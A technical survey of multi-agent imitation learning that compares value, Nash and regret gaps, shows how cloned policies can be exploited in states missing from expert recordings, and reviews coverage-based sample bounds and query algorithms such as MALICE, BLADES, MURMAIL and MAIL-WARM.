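Once an analyst has chosen an equilibrium concept for the expert, they can judge the learned policies by how much reward the players lose when everyone follows them instead of the expert's, or by how much a single player could gain by deviating from them. These two measures always agree for one agent, but with several agents, the players can lose no reward when everyone follows the learned policies even if those policies are about as exploitable as the rewards allow.

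### Value gap, Nash gap and regret gap

Let $\pi^E$ be the expert's joint policy, $\hat\pi$ the learned one, and $V_i^\pi$ player $i$'s expected total reward from the start of the game. The value gap is the largest loss any player suffers from the replacement if nobody deviates:

$$\mathrm{ValueGap}(\hat\pi)=\max_i\big(V_i^{\pi^E}-V_i^{\hat\pi}\big).$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain, so the value gap is the absolute difference $|V_1^{\pi^E}-V_1^{\hat\pi}|$. In other games the gap can be negative, because every player may do better under the learned policies than under the experts' policies.

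The Nash gap, or exploitability, measures the incentive to deviate:

$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\hat\pi)=\max_i\Big(\max_{\pi_i}V_i^{\pi_i,\hat\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\hat\pi}\Big).$$

The expert does not appear in this formula. If the learned players randomise independently, the gap is zero exactly when their policies form a Nash equilibrium. Bergerault and colleagues and *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* use this version, which takes the largest single gain. In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut and colleagues instead add the two players' gains, which in a zero-sum game with learned policies $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$ comes to

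$$\max_{\mu}V_1^{\mu,\hat\nu}-\min_{\nu}V_1^{\hat\mu,\nu}.$$

The sum is between one and two times the maximum, so the choice between them affects comparisons of numbers across papers but not whether the gap shrinks to zero.

Suppose the experts in the A-or-B game play its Nash equilibrium, and an inaccurate copy plays the quantal response equilibrium with $\lambda=1$ instead. Player 1 then receives 0.683 per round instead of 0.667, so the value gap is only 0.016. But player 2 could gain 0.205 by always choosing B, and player 1 could gain 0.041 by always choosing A. The Nash gap is 0.205 if defined as the larger of these gains and 0.246 if defined as their sum.

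In a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium expert, the value gap can't exceed the Nash gap. Player 1 can always secure the game's value $v$ by switching to an equilibrium strategy. If no switch gains player 1 more than $g$, the learned policies must already give player 1 at least $v-g$, and the same argument applies to player 2. Outside zero-sum games, the value gap can exceed the Nash gap. Suppose two players each receive 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If the experts play A and the learned policies play B, the learned policies are at an exact equilibrium, yet each player earns 1 less than the experts did.

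The regret gap extends the idea to a mediator who recommends actions. Write $V_i^{\sigma,\phi_i}$ for player $i$'s reward when the mediator follows policy $\sigma$, player $i$ applies the deviation rule $\phi_i$, and everyone else obeys. The mediator's regret and the regret gap of a learned mediator $\hat\sigma$ are

$$R(\sigma)=\max_i\max_{\phi_i}\big(V_i^{\sigma,\phi_i}-V_i^{\sigma}\big),\qquad \mathrm{RegretGap}(\hat\sigma)=R(\hat\sigma)-R(\sigma^E).$$

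If the mediator draws each player's recommendation independently, a player learns nothing about the others' actions from its own recommendation, and the regret equals the Nash gap. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell introduced the regret gap for one-shot games in *Computational Rationalization*, and Tang and colleagues extended it to Markov games.

The formula subtracts the expert's own regret, so it does not count any flaw that the copy shares with the expert. If the inaccurate pair above were the expert, a perfect copy would have a regret gap of zero, although player 2 could still gain 0.205 by deviating. A small regret gap therefore guarantees robust play only if the expert was robust. Tang and colleagues state that if nobody can gain more than $\delta_1$ by disobeying the expert and the regret gap is at most $\delta_2$, nobody can gain more than $\delta_1+\delta_2$ by disobeying the copy.

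Tang and colleagues also show why single-agent research does not need this distinction. With only one agent, deviating means switching to another policy in the same environment, so a policy's regret is the optimal value minus its own value. Subtracting the expert's regret from the learner's cancels the optimal value and leaves the value gap. With other players, the best values from deviating do not cancel, because a deviator faces the experts in one case and their imitators in the other.

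### The error that appears only after a deviation

To locate the difference, Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation against the copy into three terms:

$$V_i^{\hat\sigma,\phi_i}-V_i^{\hat\sigma}=\underbrace{V_i^{\hat\sigma,\phi_i}-V_i^{\sigma^E,\phi_i}}_{\text{copying error under deviation}}+\underbrace{V_i^{\sigma^E,\phi_i}-V_i^{\sigma^E}}_{\text{gain against the expert}}+\underbrace{V_i^{\sigma^E}-V_i^{\hat\sigma}}_{\text{loss without deviation}}.$$

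The gain against the expert depends only on the expert, so no learner can change it, and it is never positive if the expert is at equilibrium. Ordinary imitation makes the loss without deviation small. The copying error under deviation compares how the copy and the expert respond to the same deviator, so it depends on what each does in the states the deviator brings about, which the expert may never have visited in the recordings.

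A game with one decision for each player shows this. Player 2 moves first and can either stay, which ends the game with a payoff of 0 for both, or cross into a second state. There player 1 chooses between L, which earns player 1 $+1$, and R, which earns $-3$. Player 2 receives the negative of player 1's payoff. The expert player 1 would play L, so player 2 would lose 1 by crossing and always stays.

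Player 2 therefore always stays in the recordings. A clone of player 1 has no data for the second state, so by the usual convention it plays L and R with equal probability, which gives player 1 an expected payoff of $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot(-3)=-1$ there. When both clones play, player 2 stays and both earn 0, as the experts did, so the value gap is 0. But player 2 could gain 1 by crossing, so the Nash gap is 1.

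In the decomposition, crossing earns player 2 $+1$ against the clone and $-1$ against the expert, so the copying error under deviation is 2. The gain against the expert is $-1$ and the loss without deviation is 0, so the terms sum to 1.

The damage grows with the length of the game if the players remain in the second state after a crossing and player 1 chooses between L and R at every remaining step. In a game of $H$ steps, the clone loses $H-1$ on average to an opponent who crosses immediately, while the value gap is still 0. Rewards per step are bounded, so no gap can grow faster than linearly in $H$, and this game reaches that rate.

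A cleverer learner can't reliably do better with the same recordings. Suppose that L and R swap payoffs. The expert would now play R after a crossing, but player 2 would still never cross, so the recordings would be identical. In the one-decision version, a learner that plays L with probability $x$ loses an average of $3-4x$ when player 2 crosses in the original game and $4x-1$ in the swapped game. These losses add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more, and playing L half the time is the only way to keep both at 1. But a little information about the second state would be enough to make the clone safe, because it need not copy the expert exactly there. In the original game, crossing stops benefiting player 2 once player 1 plays L three quarters of the time.

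The argument depends on the second state being unlike any state in the recordings. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* points out that earlier impossibility proofs depend on the same condition. If the second state resembled recorded states in which the expert played L, a learner that generalises from features of states would have a reason to play L there too. But this resemblance is an assumption about the game that the recordings alone cannot confirm.

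### Exact copies that invite deviation

Tang and colleagues prove that a learner can match the expert's occupancy measure exactly and still have a regret gap that grows linearly with $H$, the worst possible rate.

Their proof uses a game with two players and three actions each. The expert mediator recommends action 1 to both players in the first state, which leads to a path with no rewards. If player 1 chooses action 2 instead, the game moves to a state that the expert never visits. There the expert would recommend action 3 to both players, but the copy recommends action 1. Under the copy, player 1 can choose action 2 again and reach a path with a reward of 1 at each of the remaining $H-2$ steps. Under the expert, the same deviation yields no reward because player 2 chooses action 3. The expert therefore has zero regret and the copy has a regret of $H-2$, although the two behave identically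 in every state they visit.

This is a common-payoff game, so player 1's deviation raises both players' total reward from 0 to $H-2$. The regret gap therefore counts a change that benefits both players as a failure. The expert is also a strange one to copy, since it earns nothing when $H-2$ is available. The theorem is still correct about regret, but showing that the same mechanism can hurt a player requires a game with opposed interests, such as the crossing game.

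A zero regret gap does imply a zero value gap if it holds under every reward function and the players may use any deviation rule. Tang and colleagues prove this with a reward of $-1$ for one joint action in one state and 0 for everything else. Any player can avoid the penalty by not taking their part of that joint action, so the mediator's regret is the average number of times it incurs the penalty. Equal regrets under all such rewards therefore imply equal occupancy measures, and therefore equal values. A zero regret gap under only the players' actual reward function does not guarantee a zero value gap, as in the game where the experts chose A and the copies chose B.

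Keeping the value gap small is much easier. Tang and colleagues show that if a learner clones the experts' joint policy with an average error of $\epsilon$ over the states the experts visit, the value gap is at most of order $\epsilon H^2$. The bound falls to order $\epsilon H$ for an inverse reinforcement learning method that runs its policies in the environment and matches the experts' average reward per step to within $\epsilon$ for every candidate reward function. Both rates are the same as for a single agent.

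These bounds assume that every agent follows the learned policies. That is reasonable when one operator controls all the agents, as with a company's warehouse robots or the cars in a traffic simulation. But drivers can ignore a navigation app, and a poker opponent looks for weaknesses to exploit. Practice in the environment isn't enough in such cases, because the learner can visit states missing from the recordings but can't find out what the expert would have done there. Tang and colleagues' algorithms for the regret gap therefore require either recordings that cover every state (MALICE) or an expert the learner can query (BLADES).

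### Recordings that cover every state

Bergerault and colleagues conclude that if a Nash equilibrium expert visits every state, a policy that exactly matches its state-action occupancy measure has a Nash gap of zero. The two policies are then identical, because they could differ only in states the expert never visits.

One-shot zero-sum games automatically meet the coverage condition because they have only one state, and in these games even approximate copies are safe. Suppose the payoffs lie between $-1$ and $1$, and each player's learned probabilities differ from the equilibrium ones by $\epsilon$ in total. Changing the opponent's probabilities by $\epsilon$ changes any expected payoff by at most $\epsilon$, so no strategy can earn player 1 more than $v+\epsilon$ against the learned player 2. By the same reasoning, the learned player 1 earns at least $v-\epsilon$ against anyone. Each player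 therefore gains at most $2\epsilon$ by deviating. This shows that imitation is fragile because of states that appear rarely or never in the data, not because of opposed interests alone.

The coverage condition is hard to meet in longer games. A competent player avoids losing positions and an equilibrium opponent avoids giving away winning ones, so skilled play misses exactly the positions where a deviator would want to test the copy. An experimenter can force coverage by starting some games in every possible state, which is practical in a small simulator but not in chess. Experts who make random errors, as in a quantal response equilibrium, also visit every reachable state eventually, but not necessarily often enough to help. If reaching a position takes ten mistakes in a row and each has a probability of 0.05, the position turns up about once in ten trillion games.

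The matching must include actions as well as states. Rock-paper-scissors has one state, so any two policies visit states equally often, and a learner that plays rock every time matches an equilibrium expert's state frequencies perfectly. Bergerault and colleagues prove that the failure can also be severe in games with several states, all of them visited. In their example two players share a reward, and the game starts in one of three states with equal probability. The experts choose matching actions, spend a third of their time in each state and earn an average of $\tfrac23$ per step. The learned players choose different actions from each other and also spend a third of their time in each state, but move between the states by transitions that cost 1 per step. Player 2 can gain at least

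$$\frac{5/3}{1-\gamma}$$

by going back to the expert's action, which is about 167 when $\gamma=0.99$. The largest possible Nash gap is then 200, if rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$.

In this example the value gap is just as large, because the learned players together earn $\tfrac53$ less per step than the experts. Matching states alone therefore fails even if nobody deviates, and it would also fail for a single agent whose reward depends on its actions. This result rules out guarantees for methods that match only how often the expert visits each state. Recordings without actions may still be usable if the learner can first reconstruct each action from the change of position it caused, as in chess.

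### Guarantees for approximate copies

Real copies are never exact, so developers need a bound on the Nash gap in terms of an error they can measure. Bergerault and colleagues want this bound to be consistent, meaning that it shrinks to zero with the imitation error, and tractable, meaning computable in polynomial time. The crossing game shows that no consistent bound exists for all games, because the clone there makes no error in the recorded state but has a Nash gap of 1.

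They first examine the best case. For a game $G$ and a total difference $\epsilon$ between the occupancy measures of expert and copy, they define the smallest Nash gap that any copy could have:

$$m(G,\epsilon)=\min_{\pi^E}\ \min_{\hat\pi:\ \|\rho_{\hat\pi}-\rho_{\pi^E}\|_1=\epsilon}\mathrm{NashGap}(\hat\pi),$$

where $\pi^E$ ranges over the Nash equilibria of $G$. Computing this number is PPAD-hard, even for one-shot games with two players and fully known payoffs. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player general-sum game is among the hardest of them. Computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves these hardest problems in polynomial time.

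The proof shows that anyone who could compute $m$ quickly could also find equilibria quickly. One can find which actions an approximate equilibrium uses by changing the payoffs of one action at a time and recomputing $m$. Finding the equilibrium from those actions is then a linear program, because all the actions a player uses must earn the same payoff, as in the A-or-B game.

This hardness result matters less for competitive games because it concerns general-sum games. In a zero-sum matrix game, a linear program finds an equilibrium directly, so the same argument does not show that $m$ is hard to compute. A developer also needs to know how exploitable a particular copy is more than the best case. To measure this, the developer can fix the other players' policies and solve a Markov decision process for each player in turn, which is fast in a small game with known rewards. In imitation learning,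 the usual obstacle is that the rewards are unknown.

For the worst case, Bergerault and colleagues obtain a bound that is both consistent and tractable by assuming that each expert plays a dominant strategy, meaning a policy that is a best response whatever the other players do. Let $\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}$ be the cloning error, which is the summed difference between learned and expert action probabilities, averaged over the states the experts visit, for the worst-copied player. With $n$ players and rewards between $-1$ and $1$,

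$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\hat\pi)\le\frac{2n\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Dominance tells the analyst in advance what the best deviation is. Whatever errors the copies of the other players contain, player $i$ can do no better than go back to the expert's policy $\pi_i^E$. The Nash gap is then the largest value, over all players, of

$$V_i^{\pi_i^E,\hat\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\hat\pi}=\big(V_i^{\pi_i^E,\hat\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi^E}\big)+\big(V_i^{\pi^E}-V_i^{\hat\pi}\big).$$

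Each bracket compares the full set of experts with a version in which copies replace some or all of them. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, expresses the difference in payoffs in terms of how much the policies disagree in the states that the experts visit. States outside the recordings therefore don't affect the calculation, and each bracket contributes at most $n\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}/(1-\gamma)^2$.

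The bound becomes loose when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1. Bergerault and colleagues cite an error of about 0.01 as achievable with tens of thousands of examples in small games. With two players and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound for that error guarantees a Nash gap of at most 4, while the largest possible gap is 20. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 400, twice the largest possible gap, and the error must be below 0.005 for the bound to be informative.

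The larger drawback is the assumption itself, which is false wherever good play means adapting to the opponent. Dominant strategies exist in some real settings. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, a bidder can do no better than bid what the item is worth to them. But rock-paper-scissors and the A-or-B game have no dominant strategy, and in the crossing game, staying is player 2's best response to an expert but not to a random opponent. Even the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook case of dominance, loses its dominant strategy when patient players repeat it and can react to earlier moves. Cooperating is then a better response than constant defection to an opponent who copies one's last move.

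Bergerault and colleagues relax it by measuring how far best responses move when the opponents change a little. They call a game $\delta$-continuous at the expert's equilibrium if, whenever the other players' policies change by at most $\epsilon$ on average over the expert's states, every best response of the remaining player stays within $\delta(\epsilon)$ of the expert's policy, on the same average. Under this condition

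$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\hat\pi)\le\frac{2n\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}+\delta(\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}})}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Dominant strategies correspond to $\delta=0$. At the other extreme $\delta=2$, the largest possible distance between two policies, and the bound is useless.

The bound tends to be nearly useless in competitive games, because a small change in the opponent's strategy can abruptly change the exact best response. In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent plays scissors even slightly too often, the unique best response is rock every time, at a distance of $\tfrac23+\tfrac13+\tfrac13=\tfrac43$ from equilibrium play. So $\delta(\epsilon)$ never falls below $\tfrac43$, however small the opponent's error, and the bound doesn't shrink to zero. When the players repeat the game with any $\gamma$ above $\tfrac13$, the bound exceeds the largest possible gap. Yet the one-shot argument above shows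 that neither player can gain more than $2\epsilon$ per round. $\delta$-continuity is therefore a poor guide to the actual risk in games that require randomising.

Bergerault and colleagues construct a different kind of jump, in a game where exact imitation is safe. Player 1 can reach a certain state directly or through a long chain of other states. The expert player 2 takes a point from player 1 in that state, so player 1 goes the long way, and discounting leaves the state with little weight in the expert's occupancy measure. A copy of player 2 that errs only in that state has a tiny cloning error, but it gives player 1 a point instead of taking one, so player 1's best response is now to go there directly. With $\gamma=0.9$, a chain of 73 states keeps the cloning error below 0.01. The average error can therefore be small even when the copy fails completely in a rare state, and even when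 the recordings contain that state.

Bergerault and colleagues suggest rewarding players for randomising, which smooths the best responses. They tested the effect on a two-player game of tag on a six-square grid with $\gamma=0.8$, where they could compute the equilibrium, add noise to it at 400 different levels and work out the best responses. The Nash gap and $\delta$ rose together as the noise increased, and in a second test a stronger reward for randomness lowered $\delta$. The Nash gap stayed below the bound, as the proof guarantees. This is little evidence that the bound is useful, because at $\gamma=0.8$ the bound exceeds the largest possible gap whenever $4\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}+\delta$ is greater than 0.4. They do not claim that the bound is tight, and they note that a lower $\delta$ does not necessarily mean a lower Nash gap in any particular game.

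### Very large populations

Imitation also becomes harder when a whole population adopts the learned policy. In *On Imitation in Mean-field Games*, Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023) study games with infinitely many identical players, each affected by the others only through the population's distribution over states. They measure the Nash imitation gap, which is how much one player can gain by deviating while everyone else follows the learned policy. If the population affects only the rewards, as when a crowded road is unpleasant but no slower, the gap has a bound of order $\epsilon H^2$ for cloning and $\epsilon H$ for occupancy matching, much as for a single agent. If the population also affects how players move between states, their bounds for cloning, and for occupancy matching inside a population of experts, contain the factor $(1+L_P)^H$, where $L_P$ measures the strength of that influence.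 With $L_P=0.1$ and $H=100$, this factor is about 14,000. They don't show that the exponential growth is unavoidable. They also prove a bound of order $\epsilon H^2$ for a learner that matches occupancy measures while the whole population follows the learned policy, but leave a practical algorithm to later work.

They illustrate the danger with a game that has a good state and a bad state. Players lose 1 point per step in the bad state and can never leave it. Experts always choose the safe action and stay in the good state, but the safe action becomes more likely to fail as the share of the population in the bad state rises. Suppose clones choose the unsafe action 1 per cent of the time, and the probability of failure equals that share. After eight steps, 92 per cent of the clones are in the bad state, compared with 8 per cent if the players did not influence one another. Over 50 steps, the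 average clone loses about 44 points.

However, that loss is a value gap. If a single player returns to the expert's policy among these clones, the population soon moves that player into the bad state too, and the player gains only about 0.19 over the whole game. Ramponi and colleagues' formula for this game treats the full loss as the Nash imitation gap, which is correct only if the population does not affect how a deviator moves. Their plots therefore show how quickly small errors can ruin a population's payoff, but overstate how much any one player could gain by deviating.

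## What the data must cover, and when the expert must be queried

For two-player zero-sum games, recent work shows how the number of demonstrations needed to train a robust cloned policy depends on how well they cover the states a deviating opponent can reach. It also shows what a learner can do if it can query the expert.

### Measuring coverage

Let $d^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ be the discounted share of time that players following policies $\mu$ and $\nu$ spend in state $s$, and let $d_{\mathrm{data}}(s)$ be the share of that state in the recordings. If the recordings come from the experts playing each other, $d_{\mathrm{data}}$ equals $d^{\mu^E,\nu^E}$. When player 1 deviates to $\mu$ and player 2 keeps to the expert policy, the ratio $d^{\mu,\nu^E}(s)/d_{\mathrm{data}}(s)$ measures how badly the recordings under-represent $s$. For example, if the deviator spends half the time in a state that makes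 up a thousandth of the recordings, the ratio is 500, and it would be infinite if the state were missing from the recordings.

The concentrability coefficient is the largest such ratio over all states, both players and some set of deviations. Freihaut and colleagues specify the set through a pair of policies $(\mu,\nu)$ and consider the best responses to that pair:

$$\mathcal C(\mu,\nu)=\max\left\{\max_{\mu'\in\mathrm{br}(\nu)}\max_s\frac{d^{\mu',\nu^E}(s)}{d_{\mathrm{data}}(s)},\ \max_{\nu'\in\mathrm{br}(\mu)}\max_s\frac{d^{\mu^E,\nu'}(s)}{d_{\mathrm{data}}(s)}\right\}.$$

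The deviator optimises against $\mu$ or $\nu$, but the ratio counts the states that the deviation reaches against the expert.

The coefficient for the learned policies, $\mathcal C(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)$, accounts for the deviations that most exploit them, which are the best responses to those policies. We can't know it before training, and computing it afterwards requires the rewards. The coefficient for the experts, $\mathcal C(\mu^E,\nu^E)$, accounts only for best responses to an equilibrium opponent. The largest value over all pairs, $\mathcal C_{\max}$, accounts for best responses to every possible opponent, however weak. In the crossing game, $\mathcal C(\mu^E,\nu^E)=1$ because staying is player 2's only best response to the expert, but $\mathcal C_{\max}$ is infinite because crossing is the best response to a player 1 who picks L and R equally often.

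### How many recordings cloning needs

Freihaut and colleagues prove that if the experts play a Nash equilibrium, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ cloning from $N$ recorded games gives

$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)\ \le\ \mathcal C(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)\,\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{SA\,\log^2(2S/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions, and rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$. In this bound the coefficient is the sum of the two players' largest ratios instead of the larger of them, which at most doubles it. The Nash gap is likewise the sum of both players' gains.

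The proof compares each clone with its expert against the same deviator. Let $V$ be player 1's expected reward, $\mu^*$ a best response to $\hat\nu$ and $\nu^*$ a best response to $\hat\mu$. The Nash gap then splits into

$$V^{\mu^*,\hat\nu}-V^{\hat\mu,\nu^*}=\big(V^{\mu^*,\hat\nu}-V^{\mu^*,\nu^E}\big)+\big(V^{\mu^*,\nu^E}-V^{\mu^E,\nu^*}\big)+\big(V^{\mu^E,\nu^*}-V^{\hat\mu,\nu^*}\big).$$

The middle bracket is at most zero, because neither player can gain by deviating against an equilibrium expert. If the experts are only close to equilibrium, the bracket is at most their own Nash gap, so the bound must include that gap.

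In the first bracket, $\mu^*$ plays once against the clone and once against the expert. The performance difference lemma then gives

$$V^{\mu^*,\hat\nu}-V^{\mu^*,\nu^E}\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{\mu^*,\nu^E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\nu^E(\cdot\mid s_t),\hat\nu(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The expectation is over the states that $\mu^*$ reaches against the expert, but the recordings come from a different distribution of states. Switching to the recorded distribution multiplies the bound by at most the largest ratio between the two, which is how the concentrability coefficient enters.

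The remaining step is to bound the estimation error. In a state that appears $N(s)$ times, the error of the estimated probabilities is of order $\sqrt{A/N(s)}$. Rare states have larger errors but carry less weight in the recorded mixture, so the weighted average error is of order $\sqrt{SA/N}$. The same steps applied to the last bracket complete the proof. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from how much a single wrong action can reduce the payoff over the rest of the game, and the other from the number of steps at which the clone can err.

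The bound implies that the number of recordings needed quadruples when the target gap is halved or the coefficient is doubled. It is much less informative about the actual number. With 72 states, four actions per player, $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta=0.05$ and the best possible coverage, it guarantees a Nash gap below 1 only after about 47 billion games.

### Covering rational deviations is not enough

The impossibility result of Freihaut and colleagues for recorded play concerns games in which $\mathcal C(\mu^E,\nu^E)$ is infinite. Its proof uses a family of games that share one unrecorded state. In that state each player's expert has a safe action, which differs between games. A player who enters the state and then plays safely loses nothing against the expert, so entering is a best response and the coefficient is infinite. The recordings are the same in every game of the family, so a learner can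 only guess the safe action, and it can lose a point at every later step if it guesses wrong. Knowing the transitions doesn't help, because each combination of actions leads to a different unrecorded state and only the unknown rewards distinguish the good states from the bad.

In October 2025, Freihaut and colleagues used a three-state game in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* to reject the remaining possibility that a finite $\mathcal C(\mu^E,\nu^E)$ would be enough. In their first paper, they had expected cloning to work well when each expert policy is the only best response to the other.

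Player 2 moves first. One action leads to a second state where both players earn nothing, and the other to a third state where they play a skewed version of matching pennies. Player 1's payoffs there are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1+\Delta&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

At equilibrium, player 1 picks the first row with probability $2/(4+\Delta)$ and wins $\Delta/(4+\Delta)$ on average. For $\Delta=0.2$, these values are 0.476 and 0.048. Player 2 would lose player 1's average win by entering the third state, so it never does. The second state is player 2's only sensible choice against the expert, and $\mathcal C(\mu^E,\nu^E)=1$.

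Suppose a learner who has never seen the third state always picks the first row there. Player 2 can then enter that state, pick the second column and win 1. Freihaut and colleagues call this move irrational against the true expert, but an opponent of the learner has no reason to play as if facing the expert. The data must therefore cover deviations that make sense only against a flawed copy of the expert, and $\mathcal C_{\max}$ measures this coverage.

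The theorem's proof does not quite work with the published payoffs. A learner that picks each row half the time in the third state holds player 2 to 0 there, the same payoff player 2 gets in the second state. This learner is therefore not exploitable from the start of the game, but the proof measures its loss within the third state. Setting player 1's payoff in the second state just below the value of the third fixes this. Player 2 then still avoids the third state against the expert, but gains by entering it as soon as the learner strays noticeably from the expert's probabilities. For unlimited data, the crossing game gives the same conclusion without this change, since any learner can lose at least 1 in one of the game's two versions.

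The three-state game also shows how much data a learner needs when the third state is rare but not absent, for example because an experimenter starts one game in a thousand there. Then $\mathcal C_{\max}=1{,}000$. Suppose $\Delta$ is either 0.1 or 0.2, so that the expert picks the first row with probability 0.488 or 0.476. Telling these two apart with 95 per cent reliability takes about 20,000 observations of the third state, or about 20 million games. The general lower bound is

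$$N=\Omega\!\left(\frac{\mathcal C_{\max}}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

for a Nash gap of order $\varepsilon$. With $\mathcal C_{\max}=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ it comes to the order of 100,000 samples. That figure drops the constants, which are large in this game.

Freihaut and colleagues call cloning rate-optimal because the amount of data it requires, like the lower bound, grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The two bounds match only in their dependence on $\varepsilon$. Cloning's bound contains $\mathcal C_{\max}^2$ and the lower bound only $\mathcal C_{\max}$, so for a coefficient of 1,000 they differ by a factor of 1,000, before counting states, actions and steps. Both bounds are worst-case, so a clone can still succeed when $\mathcal C_{\max}$ is infinite, as the learner that happens to play evenly in the third state does. The coefficient is also hard to use as a warning sign in practice,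 because Freihaut and colleagues find it difficult to compute even for a small grid.

A similar condition applies to learners who can see rewards. According to Freihaut and colleagues, Cui and Du (2022), in *When are offline two-player zero-sum Markov games solvable?*, studied fixed datasets of actions and rewards whose players need not be experts. Data on equilibrium play alone are not enough in this setting either, because the dataset must cover every pair of policies in which one player follows the equilibrium and the other plays any policy. The proof uses two one-shot games that differ only in the payoff of one joint action but have different equilibria, so a learner whose data lack that joint action cannot tell the games apart. An imitator does not need to tell them apart, because it can copy the expert's recorded equilibrium actions. Imitation is difficult in states where the expert's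 actions are missing, so its coverage condition concerns states rather than joint actions.

### Reweighting the recordings or querying the expert

Tang and colleagues start from a stronger condition, that the experts visit every state with frequency at least $\beta$. No ratio can then exceed $1/\beta$. For a clone with average copying error $\epsilon$ they obtain a regret gap of order

$$\frac{\epsilon\,u\,H}{\beta},$$

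where $H$ is the number of steps and $u$ limits how much one joint action can change a player's expected return when the others follow the expert. They construct a game in which a clone does this badly. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same worst case. The factor $1/\beta$ can grow exponentially with the length of the game.

MALICE, the first of their two algorithms, removes this factor by reweighting the recordings. In each round it considers every possible deviation $\phi_i$ from the current mediator $\hat\sigma$ and gives a recorded state more weight if the deviation reaches it more often than the expert did:

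$$\ell(\sigma)=\max_{i,\phi_i}\ \mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\sigma^E}}\left[\frac{d^{\hat\sigma,\phi_i}(s)}{d^{\sigma^E}(s)}\,\ell\big(\sigma^E(s),\sigma(s)\big)\right].$$

If the algorithm reduces this loss to $\epsilon$, the regret gap is of order $\epsilon uH$. MALICE still needs full coverage because the weights are infinite for states missing from the data. Even with coverage, a small $\epsilon$ is harder to reach than a small cloning error. A clone that always errs in a state that makes up a thousandth of the recordings has a cloning error of only 0.001, but its MALICE loss is 1 if some deviator can spend all their time in that state.

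Their other algorithm, BLADES, extends DAgger to several players and so needs no coverage. In each round, it queries the expert at the states the learner's policy reaches against every possible deviation. The guarantee is again of order $\epsilon uH$.

Both algorithms loop over all deviations, so neither is practical. A deviation assigns an action to every combination of state and recommended action. With 72 states and four actions, there are $4^{288}$ deviations, or about $10^{173}$. Tang and colleagues also don't calculate how many recordings or answers are needed to reach a given $\epsilon$.

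Freihaut and colleagues' algorithm, MAIL-BRO, avoids the loop by considering only the deviation that hurts the current clone most. In each round, an oracle supplies a best response to each clone. The clone plays against this best response, the learner picks a state from the resulting play, and the expert says what it would do there. The learner then makes the clone a little more likely to choose the expert's action in that state. At the end, the learner returns the clones from a randomly chosen round.

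The method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ queries to reach a Nash gap of $\varepsilon$. The analysis bounds the gap by the square root of the average squared disagreement between clone and expert, and that average is of order $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds, so the gap falls only as $K^{-1/4}$. The oracle is a bigger problem, since finding a best response requires the rewards that the learner is supposed to lack. An analyst who had both the rewards and a simulator could compute an equilibrium of a small zero-sum game without an expert. Assuming an oracle makes more sense if the oracle is a real opponent who knows their own interests.

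MURMAIL, from the same paper, replaces the best response with a deviator who looks for states where clone and expert disagree. To train a deviator against the clone $\mu_k$, the algorithm uses an artificial reward of

$$\|\mu^E(\cdot\mid s)-\mu_k(\cdot\mid s)\|^2$$

in each state. The learner doesn't know $\mu^E$, but it can estimate this reward without bias from two independent answers $a$ and $a'$ by the expert in the same state:

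$$\mathbf 1\{a=a'\}-2\mu_k(a\mid s)+\|\mu_k(\cdot\mid s)\|^2.$$

Suppose the expert chooses L and R equally often and the clone always chooses L. The true squared distance is 0.5. The expert's two answers agree half the time and the first is L half the time, so the estimate also averages $0.5-2\cdot0.5+1=0.5$.

MURMAIL does not use the actual rewards, so it needs no oracle. But it runs for roughly $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rounds, and each contains a reinforcement learning problem that takes about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ queries. The total is of order $\varepsilon^{-8}$, so halving the target gap $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of queries by 256.

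### Exploring first and cloning afterwards

MAIL-WARM, which Freihaut and colleagues introduced in October 2025, separates exploration from imitation. The cloning proof shows that a clone of player 2 needs good data on the states that player 1 can reach against the expert player 2. The learner can collect this data before it has a clone.

The learner has the expert play as player 2 throughout and controls player 1 itself. For each state $s$ and step $h$, it sets up an artificial task that rewards player 1 only for being in $s$ at step $h$. It runs EULER, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on this task to produce a collection of policies that reach $s$ at step $h$ as often as possible. The learner pools the policies from all the tasks, draws one at random for each new game, and records how the expert responds. It then uses ordinary cloning on these recordings to produce the copy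 of player 2. Finally, it swaps the roles and repeats the procedure to copy player 1.

In the crossing game, for example, the expert plays as player 1 and the learner as player 2. One of the artificial tasks rewards player 2 for reaching the second state, so player 2 learns to cross, and the expert replies with L. The learner has then recorded the reply that was missing from equilibrium play, without being told the game's rewards or which deviations would be profitable.

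If some deviation can reach a state at a given step with at least a small probability, no deviation visits that state, or takes any action there, more than $2SAH$ times as often as the pooled policies do. The remaining states are so hard to reach that mistakes there matter little. Exploration therefore replaces a coefficient that may be infinite with this known bound, which gives the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate of cloning. Freihaut and colleagues show that no method with queries can improve on this rate. Their proof reuses the skewed matching pennies as a one-state game, where a learner must still estimate the expert's probabilities from samples.

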